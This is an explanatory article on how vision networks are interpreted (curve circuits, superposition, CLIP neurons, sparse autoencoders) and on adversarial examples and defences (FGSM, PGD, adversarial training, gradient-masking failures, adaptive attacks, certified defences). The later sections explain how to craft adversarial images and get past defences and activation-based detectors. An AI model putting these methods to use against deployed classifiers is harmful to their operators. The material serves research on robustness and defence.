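The earlier layers repeat the pattern. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, described the sequence in the Alignment Newsletter. Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at one angle, combine into rough line detectors. These combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors, which then combine into the full curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights follow the shape that the next neuron detects.

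A second regularity keeps the analysis manageable. Rotating both detectors by the same angle $\alpha$ gives nearly the same grid of weights, also rotated:

$$W_{\theta+\alpha,\,\phi+\alpha}(R_\alpha d) \approx W_{\theta\phi}(d)$$

$R_\alpha$ is a rotation by $\alpha$. Because of this property, called equivariance, someone who understands one detector largely understands the other nine. Shah estimated that equivariance reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

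The strongest evidence for the explanation is that somebody used it to build a working copy. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes this artificial version, whose weights a person chose rather than training them. According to Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a short Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. Shah put the total at around 50,000 parameters and noted that the person who set them did not look at the originals. When the researchers showed both sets of neurons the same computer-drawn curves, the artificial neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

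This shows that the algorithm the researchers described is enough to detect curves, but not that the trained network does nothing else. Clean drawings are also the inputs on which a hand-written detector is most likely to work. Unlike the trained version, the artificial one did not handle varied colours and textures, so the explanation left out part of what the real weights do. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open problems, includes the question of whether hand-written curve detectors could handle colour.

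### Blurred backgrounds and dog heads

People might have guessed that the network would detect curves, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the series, describes fifteen neurons in layer 3a that nobody had expected. Each responds when one side of its patch of the image contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Olah and colleagues did not understand these neurons at first, but concluded that they help to find the edges of objects, since the background of a photograph is often out of focus. As with curves, different neurons in the group respond most strongly to different orientations.

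A larger circuit, spanning four layers, detects dogs' heads. The network has one set of neurons for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and for three layers the two sets run in parallel and inhibit each other. Some of these neurons respond to a head joined to a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side. Neurons in the last layer of the circuit take positive input from both sets, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The researchers had expected something cruder, because a network could recognize dogs fairly well by adding up evidence for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

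Experiments can test an account of a circuit like this one, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing it. Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Olah and colleagues relied on this kind of test when they answered the complaint that their work was too qualitative to be scientific. They also pointed out that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result, made by looking through a microscope. That example shows qualitative work can matter, but plenty of qualitative observations have led nowhere. The prediction about right-facing animals is better evidence, though it concerns only one circuit in a network of thousands of neurons.

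### A car detector that disappears into the dogs

One polysemantic neuron responds to both cats and cars. Feature visualization produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things, so the neuron is not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to reading circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can tell from the weight which ones matter.

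One circuit suggested why some neurons respond to unrelated things. A neuron in layer 4c, past the middle of the network, responds to cars. Its weights from the layer below are positive for windows at the top of its image patch and for wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no comparable car neuron, and the car neuron's outgoing weights go mostly to neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors. The network had separated cars from other things and then mixed them up again, so it is unlikely that the mixing happens because cars and dogs are hard to tell apart.

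Olah and colleagues called this arrangement superposition and proposed that it saves neurons. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of directions that are almost perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$. Suppose a layer stores cars along a direction $d_1$ and dogs along $d_2$, both of length one, with strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$. A later neuron that uses $d_1$ as its weights computes

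$$d_1 \cdot (f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2) = f_1 + f_2 \, (d_1 \cdot d_2)$$

If the overlap $d_1 \cdot d_2$ is 0.1, a photograph with a dog of strength 8 and no car gives a car reading of 0.8, which a small negative bias can remove. A car of strength 5 with no dog gives a car reading of exactly 5. Errors matter only when both are present or when many features are active at once, so the arrangement causes little error for things that rarely appear in the same photograph.

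If superposition is common, single neurons are often the wrong thing to study, because the features would be directions spread over many neurons. A researcher inspecting one neuron at a time would see only confusing mixtures of features. The claim that features are directions allowed for this, but nearly all the early work looked at single neurons because nobody had a reliable way to find the other directions. The car circuit was also only one example of superposition. Researchers later studied superposition in very small networks built for the purpose.

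### Do other networks have the same features?

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw some low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. Earlier researchers had shown that neurons in different networks often have correlated activations. This is weak evidence that the features are the same, because a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's whole body would activate on many of the same photographs.

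The circuits team could not meet its own standard for establishing universality, which was to identify the same features over several layers in several networks and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network. The similarities they had found were in the early layers, where universality is least surprising, since researchers had long known that the first layer of almost any vision network learns Gabor filters.

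Residual networks such as ResNetV2-50 raise a particular doubt. In InceptionV1 each layer replaces the output of the one before. In a residual network each block of layers adds its output to its input,

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + g_l(x_l)$$

so a feature can build up a little at a time over many blocks. The curve circuit has a clear place where early detectors turn into full ones, and a residual network may have none. Finding a curve detector in ResNetV2-50 therefore shows that the feature recurs without showing that the circuit does. *Image Model Interpretability* also lists as an open question how well circuits methods could reverse engineer a ResNet.

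Other kinds of training may not produce readable features. Olah noted in his slides that some models trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games seem largely not to learn neurons that track meaningful things in the game, and he listed the conditions under which meaningful features form as an open problem. This counts against the strong version of universality, which covers tasks as well as models, and it involves the kind of system that safety researchers worried about most at the time.

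Olah and colleagues also wondered whether brains would have the same features. Biologists already believed that some neurons in animals detect curves, and some neuroscientists suggested that high-low frequency detectors, first seen in a network, might later be found in animals. In 2026 the Bernstein Network, a computational neuroscience organization, described newly discovered visual neurons whose receptive fields have two parts tuned to different spatial frequencies. These neurons only loosely resemble the artificial ones, which compare fine detail with smoothness across a boundary. In the biological neurons, one part responds to textures and the other only to precisely arranged patterns, such as the mouth and nose on a face.

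### Neurons for Spider-Man

CLIP, a larger OpenAI model, learned from pictures and their captions instead of a fixed list of labels. Training pushes it to turn an image and its caption into similar lists of numbers. It can still classify a picture by choosing the best match from several candidate captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues applied feature visualization and dataset examples to the half of CLIP that processes images.

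Circuits researchers found neurons that respond to an idea in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider", and also to other characters from the films and comics. Other neurons respond to famous people, regions, emotions and religions. A neuron for positive feeling responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". Some neurons encode stereotypes. For example, a terrorism neuron responds to images connected with the Middle East. Earlier circuits work had mostly described visual parts such as curves, fur and wheels, whereas these neurons seemed to stand for people and topics.

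Because CLIP responded to written words, adding a label to an object could change its answer. When Goh and colleagues taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP's answer changed from "Granny Smith" to "iPod" with near certainty. Shah objected to calling this a stupid mistake, because CLIP had to choose a single label for a picture containing both an apple and a word. Others found that wording the candidate captions more carefully greatly reduced the effect, which supports his objection.

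CLIP also showed the limits of looking for single neurons. It can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no obvious combination of neurons, such as "California" plus "city", that represented it. Superposition would explain this, but so would several other hypotheses.

### Chosen neurons and random ones

The circuits articles covered the neurons that the researchers understood best. According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. The early layers have only about a thousand neurons, so the share in the rest of the network was probably closer to a quarter. This selection doesn't cast doubt on the curve detectors, but it makes them a poor guide to the typical neuron. On another slide, Olah wrote that no human understood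 any non-trivial neural network, and he proposed that the field take on the challenge of fully understanding one, probably InceptionV1.

Larger networks might be easier to interpret for two reasons. Networks trained on more data make decisions that agree more with people's, so they may rely on features that people recognize. Larger networks also have more neurons, so they have less need to store several features in each one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine networks that ranged in size from InceptionV1 to one with 89 million parameters, and in training data from about 1 million images to 400 million. They drew 84 units per network at random from chosen layers to avoid hand-picking examples.

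Crowd workers did much the same task as in Borowski and colleagues' study, choosing which of two new photographs activated a unit more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right roughly 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most modern designs were slightly harder. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, were not easier to interpret either. Synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples helped people more than those from the ordinary version, but photographs were still better.

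The 80% score depended on an easy test, in which the two new photographs came from the very top and bottom of the unit's range over all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Scores fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to the 50% expected from guessing when they were synthetic. Units that were easy to interpret at their strongest activations were not reliably easy to interpret at weaker ones, so people could say much less about the range in which a unit usually operates.

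These results are strong evidence against the idea that a channel is a natural unit of meaning. They are weaker evidence about features in general because the experiment assumed, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged, that each feature corresponds to a single unit. If networks store features in superposition, random channels should be hard to read whatever the size of the network. The circuits researchers also used evidence that the crowd workers never saw, including weights and computer-drawn stimuli. Even with better evidence, though, an approach that needs months of expert work to understand ten neurons is hard to scale.

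### Back to InceptionV1 with a better tool

By 2024 researchers working on language models had a method for finding directions that do not line up with neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few items from a long list of learned directions $d_i$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for most features on any given input. Training minimizes the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength of the features,

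$$\Big\| x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

and the penalty is what keeps most of the strengths at zero. Liv Gorton, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the network's first five layers, with up to eight times as many features as neurons.

The original ten curve detectors leave gaps in the full circle of orientations, two of them fairly large, where no neuron responds strongly. Gorton tested her features with the same kind of computer-drawn curves that the circuits researchers had used. Some features matched the known detectors, and others filled several of the gaps. The layer represented curves at these orientations across multiple neurons, so inspecting one neuron at a time would not reveal them.

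Gorton also found separate features inside neurons whose behavior had puzzled the original team. One neuron in layer 3b responds to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur. Neuron 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it into a detector for each curve and a third feature that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder. When she trained new autoencoders with a larger penalty $\lambda$, the combined feature grew weaker and the two single-curve features grew stronger, as one would expect if she was right.

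Her results were examples, and she said she was not yet trying to show systematically that they were typical. She had trained the autoencoders for 3a and 3b on only one of the parallel filter branches in each module because she expected each feature to stay within a branch. But when she later trained one on the whole of layer 3b, many features were spread widely across the branches, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its weight in the 5 × 5 branch. The features she had reported were still valid, but autoencoders trained on one branch would miss other features.

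*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work with a variant of the sparse autoencoder that allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. It gives examples of superposition both within and across layers. It concludes that more work is needed to understand InceptionV1 "on a zoomed out scale", and Olah's challenge was still unmet after five years.

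### Circuits in vision transformers

Many recent vision models are transformers, the kind of network that language models use. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes similar features and circuits in these networks despite their different design, which gives some support to universality. The paper also explains why vision transformers are harder to interpret than language models. People often cannot put visual features into words. An image has many more patches than there are words in the short sentences that researchers usually study. Vision also offers few obvious narrow tasks comparable to making a verb agree with its subject in language.

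Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, argued that earlier work on vision had mostly identified important neurons without showing how information moves between them. Their method searches for the connections a network needs to recognize a class such as "zebra". They start with a photograph $x$ and a copy $\tilde{x}$ in which a program has cut out the zebra and filled the hole with plausible background, and record what each component of the network outputs for both. The input to a component $v$ is then

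$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

where $r_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. The search starts with every connection in the circuit and tries removing them one at a time. A removed connection carries the output for the picture without the zebra. If the score for "zebra" hardly changes, the connection stays out. To check the circuit that is left, the researchers measure how accurately the network classifies images when only the remaining connections carry the original information.

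Żukowska and colleagues found circuits that passed this check with up to ten times fewer connections than earlier methods needed. They also found the circuits through which written words mislead CLIP, and could defend against this attack by suppressing activity along those connections. Swapping a few of the example images can change a circuit found this way, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this with stability guarantees.

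The word "circuit" has changed meaning since 2020. A person could look at the curve circuit's weights and see why it detects a curve. The newer search runs automatically on much larger networks and finds which connections are enough for a task, without explaining what any of them computes.

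## How are adversarial images made, and what defends against them?

InceptionV1, the network that the circuits researchers analyzed, also labelled an altered image of a panda as a gibbon. Knowing how the network detects curves did not help anyone prevent that mistake. Other researchers had been studying such mistakes since 2013, asking how small a change could make a classifier fail and whether training could remove the weakness.

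### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took a correctly labelled image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ output $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

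Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they used an optimizer to minimize $c\,|r| + L(x+r, l)$ instead. This balances the size of the change against the loss for the wrong label.

The search succeeded on every image tested. AlexNet, the classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". Pixel values typically changed by 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

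Random changes to an image do far less damage than calculated ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Calculated changes about sixteen times smaller made it get every digit wrong.

The altered images also fooled networks they were not made for. A smaller MNIST network, trained separately, mislabeled 20.3% of the images made to fool a larger one, while larger random noise caused no errors. Some images fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can therefore train a substitute, make images that fool it, and try them on the real target.

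### One step along the gradient

The optimizer was too slow for anyone to generate adversarial examples in bulk. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct label. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. For the panda, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. To target a particular wrong label $t$, an attacker takes the gradient of the loss for $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes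 both versions.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained with a linear model why such tiny changes can matter. Suppose a score is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. Adding a change $\eta$ to the input adds $w \cdot \eta$ to the score. If no value may move by more than $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice is $\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$, which makes every term push the same way:

$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon \, m \, n$$

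where $n$ is now the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. With 10,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and a change of 0.01 to each input, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. If the score is a logit, that multiplies the odds of its label by about 2.7. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the score by about 0.01. The calculated shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs while the largest change to any one of them stays the same, so a large picture gives an attacker plenty to work with.

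ReLUs make a neural network behave like a weighted sum when its input changes only slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their method as evidence that this is enough to make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and people can still read the digits after a change of this size. Later researchers disagreed about whether linearity is the main reason that adversarial examples exist.

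### What the attacker may do

"Robust" has no definite meaning until somebody says what the attacker can do, since anyone allowed to replace the whole picture will always win. A threat model settles this. It usually names a measure of distance, known as a norm, and a radius that the change $\delta$ may not exceed. The two common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

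The first limits the largest change to any single value, and the second limits the total. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, so each value may change by up to 8 of the 256 brightness levels. These limits are a proxy for changes too small for a person to notice, and they don't cover rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object.

The threat model also includes what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's design and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the network's answers, or attack a substitute network.

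Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard white-box attack. It repeats the gradient sign step many times with a smaller step size $\alpha$, and after each step pulls the image back within the limit:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

$\Pi$ is the projection, which for the first of the two norms is clipping. For example, if a pixel's original value is 100, the limit is 8 and the step size is 2, the attack starts at a random value between 92 and 108, say 105. If the gradient keeps pointing toward an increase, the value goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection clips to 108. If the gradient's sign later flips because other pixels have changed, the value comes down again, a correction that a single large step cannot make.

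Like feature visualization, PGD can end on a peak that is not the highest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image. The attack reached many different peaks, but they were all about equally high. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. If so, a network that withstood PGD would also withstand other attacks of this kind.

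### Training on the worst case

An obvious defence is to include adversarial examples in training, with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the gradient sign method, and their network's error on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they tested it with the same one-step attack they had trained against. Mądry and colleagues found that when the allowed change is large, networks trained this way overfit to the narrow set of images the one-step attack produces and have no resistance to PGD.

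Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as one objective with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

$S$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even then. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on unmodified images, whereas this objective minimizes the average worst-case loss. If the trainer could bring it close to zero, no allowed change would fool the network on images like those in training.

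One round of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 runs like this:

1. The program draws a batch of labelled training images.
2. With the weights fixed, it attacks each image. It starts at a random point within 8 brightness levels of the original and takes seven PGD steps of size 2.
3. It computes the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. It moves the weights one step against the gradient of that loss.

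Because the weights have changed, the program makes new altered images the next time it uses the same photographs. Step 4 treats $\delta$ as fixed, although a different $\theta$ would have led to a different $\delta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network under PGD, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

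The resulting network classified 45.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Its accuracy was 50.0% under a weaker seven-step attack, and 64.2% when that seven-step attack was computed on a separately trained copy, as a black-box attacker might do. On MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 89.3% against their strongest attack. They thought secure networks were within reach, though they called the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory.

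Making networks robust could reduce their accuracy on unaltered images. The same CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on these images after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Robustness also required a much larger network. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label, although normal training worked well on them. Mądry and colleagues explained the need for a larger network by picturing images as points on a plane. A straight line may be enough to separate two groups of points, but if each point becomes a square of allowed changes, the boundary has to bend around the squares. On MNIST, accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, and Goodfellow and colleagues, who used a weaker attack, had even seen error on unaltered images fall slightly.

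### Defences that only hid the gradient

Adversarial training was one of many proposed defences, and most of the others seemed to work better. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Adversarial examples still existed for these networks, but the usual way of finding them no longer worked.

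Suppose a defender puts a clean-up step $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, so that the system computes $f(g(x))$. The step removes fine noise in some way that has no derivative, such as rounding. An attacker who asks for the gradient gets zero or nonsense, and PGD has no direction to follow. But $g$ must return almost the same picture, or the classifier would stop working, so $g(x) \approx x$ and its derivative is roughly that of a function that does nothing. The attacker can therefore run the image through the real system and, when computing the gradient, pretend that $g$ is absent:

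$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}$$

Each step is slightly off, but over many steps the errors matter little. Some defences with such parts failed completely against this trick.

Other defences changed the picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random changes, much as feature visualization averages over random shifts and rotations. A third kind of defence ran the picture through a long chain of computations, which made the gradient shrink to nothing or blow up. Athalye and colleagues attacked these defences by rewriting the problem in other variables, so that the gradient did not have to pass through the chain.

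Of the seven defences that hid the gradient, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six completely and one partly, within the attack limits each paper had set. Under attack, four fell to 0% accuracy, two fell to 5% and 9%, and the seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. Three of the seven papers had also proposed adding adversarial training, but these figures are for the defences without it. The two defences that did not hide the gradient were both forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to what they had claimed.

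Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that should make a researcher suspicious:

- A one-step attack works better than a repeated one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails. This one is conclusive, since such an attacker could swap in a picture of something else.

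### Attacks made to measure

After this, researchers began testing defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the specific defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of defences tested this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from major conferences, leaving most no more robust than an undefended network.

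Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen papers that illustrated different ideas and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list, so the thirteen were not a random sample. But they chose the papers before seeing which attacks worked. When they sent their results to the people behind each defence, all but one group replied and agreed that the attacks were effective.

The attacks that broke these defences needed no new techniques, because the original tests had failed through poor choices of attack. Many researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some had maximized a quantity that poorly tracked whether an attack succeeded, so even a perfect optimizer would have missed adversarial examples. Defences with many parts often depended on one or two of them, and attacking only those parts was simpler and more effective.

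Some defences tried to detect adversarial images by checking for unusual activity inside the network. Tramèr and colleagues got past many of them by altering the input until its activations in an inner layer matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, so detectors that rely on those activations find little unusual.

Another of the thirteen defenses replaced the ReLU with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image changes which activations are kept, so the output jumps abruptly and the gradient carries no information. This defense, published in 2020, has the same problem identified in 2018. When the gradient is useless, Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacks that use only the network's scores or final labels.

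Many papers also claimed that their defence worked best when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If a new component stops PGD from finding adversarial examples, PGD also fails during training, so the network trains on images that are too easy.

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. One successful attack shows that a defence fails on that image, but a defence that withstands a hundred attacks may still fail against one nobody has thought of. Any accuracy measured by attacking a network is therefore an upper limit on its true worst-case accuracy.

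### Proofs in place of attacks

A certified defence gives a lower limit on robustness by proving that no change within the radius can alter the label. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced one of the first that could be part of training. Steinhardt also worked on AI safety, but the paper's introduction motivates the work with the security of existing systems and the hope of ending the arms race between attackers and defenders.

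Their proof starts from the linear argument. Let $f(x)$ be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, so that an attack succeeds if it makes $f$ positive. Then, for any allowed change,

$$f(\tilde{x}) \le f(x) + \epsilon \max_{x'} \|\nabla f(x')\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the sizes of the entries and the maximum covers every image $x'$ within the limit. For a weighted sum, the gradient is just $w$ and the second term is Goodfellow's $\epsilon m n$. For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on which neurons are active, and finding the worst combination is too hard to do exactly. Raghunathan and colleagues replaced it with an easier problem whose answer is never smaller than the true one. If the resulting bound is below zero for every wrong label, the image is safe.

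They trained a network both to classify correctly and to keep this bound small. On MNIST it mislabelled 4.2% of unaltered digits, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack moving each pixel by up to 0.1 could push the error above 35%. This is much weaker than Mądry's 89.3% accuracy against changes three times as large, but it also holds against attacks not yet invented. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), by the same three researchers, extended the certificates to ReLU networks of any design, including some not trained for certification.

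Such calculations did not scale to ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got there by making no attempt to analyse the network. They took any classifier $f$ and built a new one, $g$, that puts the question to a vote. It makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through $f$ and returns the most common label:

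$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel value. Let $p_A$ be the share of the vote that goes to the winning label and $p_B$ the share of the runner-up. The label that $g$ gives cannot change as long as the attacker's change is shorter, in the $\|\cdot\|_2$ norm, than

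$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the winner has 90% and the runner-up 10%, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.28 and −1.28, and $R$ is 0.64. If the winner has 99% and the runner-up 1%, $R$ rises to 1.16.

The guarantee holds because moving the picture a short way moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same short way, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier, out of all those consistent with the observed vote, would lose the most votes from the move. The answer is one that divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the winner's share is $p_A$ before a change of length $\|\delta\|_2$, even this worst classifier still gives it

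$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With only two labels, the winning label stays the same while this is above one half. Solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives $\sigma \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the formula above with $p_B = 1 - p_A$. The argument uses nothing about the network except the vote, so it works for a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone.

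A computer can only estimate the vote by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of error, set at 0.1%. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate took about a hundred copies and 0.15 seconds. The base network has to train on noisy pictures, or it classifies the copies poorly.

On ImageNet, 49% of the test pictures got a correct label certified for changes of length up to 0.5. The figure was 37% for length 1 and 12% for length 3. Certifying larger changes takes more noise, which destroys detail, so ordinary accuracy drops from 67% for the classifier used at length 0.5 to 44% for the one used at length 3. A change of length 1 can move 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each. But an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them would move each by only a third of a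 level.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes a "Shadow Attack" on certified defences. A correct certificate rules out errors within its radius, so such an attack can only succeed outside that radius, for example with a change that is larger by the chosen norm but still hard to see.

### Scores on CIFAR-10, and how people do

Because so many defences had failed, researchers wanted a common test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack, against every entry. AutoAttack combines white-box and black-box methods and needs no manual tuning. Using a standard set of attacks is in tension with the conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and Croce and colleagues also invite researchers to submit results from custom attacks, especially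 where AutoAttack seems to have overestimated a defence. The scores are best read as upper limits on robustness.

By 2024 the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 score for changes of up to 8/255 was about 71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised it to 73.71%, with 93.68% on unaltered images. Their network beats Mądry's on both measures, but it is still less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary classifiers, which get nearly 100%. The method is still adversarial training, and most of the gain since 2017 has come from larger networks and from millions of artificial training images made by generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their network on 500 million images, and the ten-step attack in each round meant that training took about nine times as much computation as normal.

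Human accuracy on the attacked images is less certain. The research team's network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images, and three members of the team classified those by eye. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, the three would have averaged 90.46% on the full set. This is a rough figure from three people who knew the project, and it favours people over the network because the attack targeted the network and not human eyesight.

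The team judged that 727 of the images no longer matched their labels. Some had become unrecognizable, and in 39% of the 727 the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. An attack on a robust network can apparently turn a picture of a horse into a fair picture of something else within the 8/255 limit, in which case the network's answer shouldn't count as a mistake. Without those images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so bad test images help explain why nobody reaches 100% but not why the network does worse than people.

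*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also objects to the 8/255 limit, but for a different reason, arguing that attacks of this size are unrealistically strong because simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images. But AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues had shown that attackers who adapt to a defense can often defeat it.

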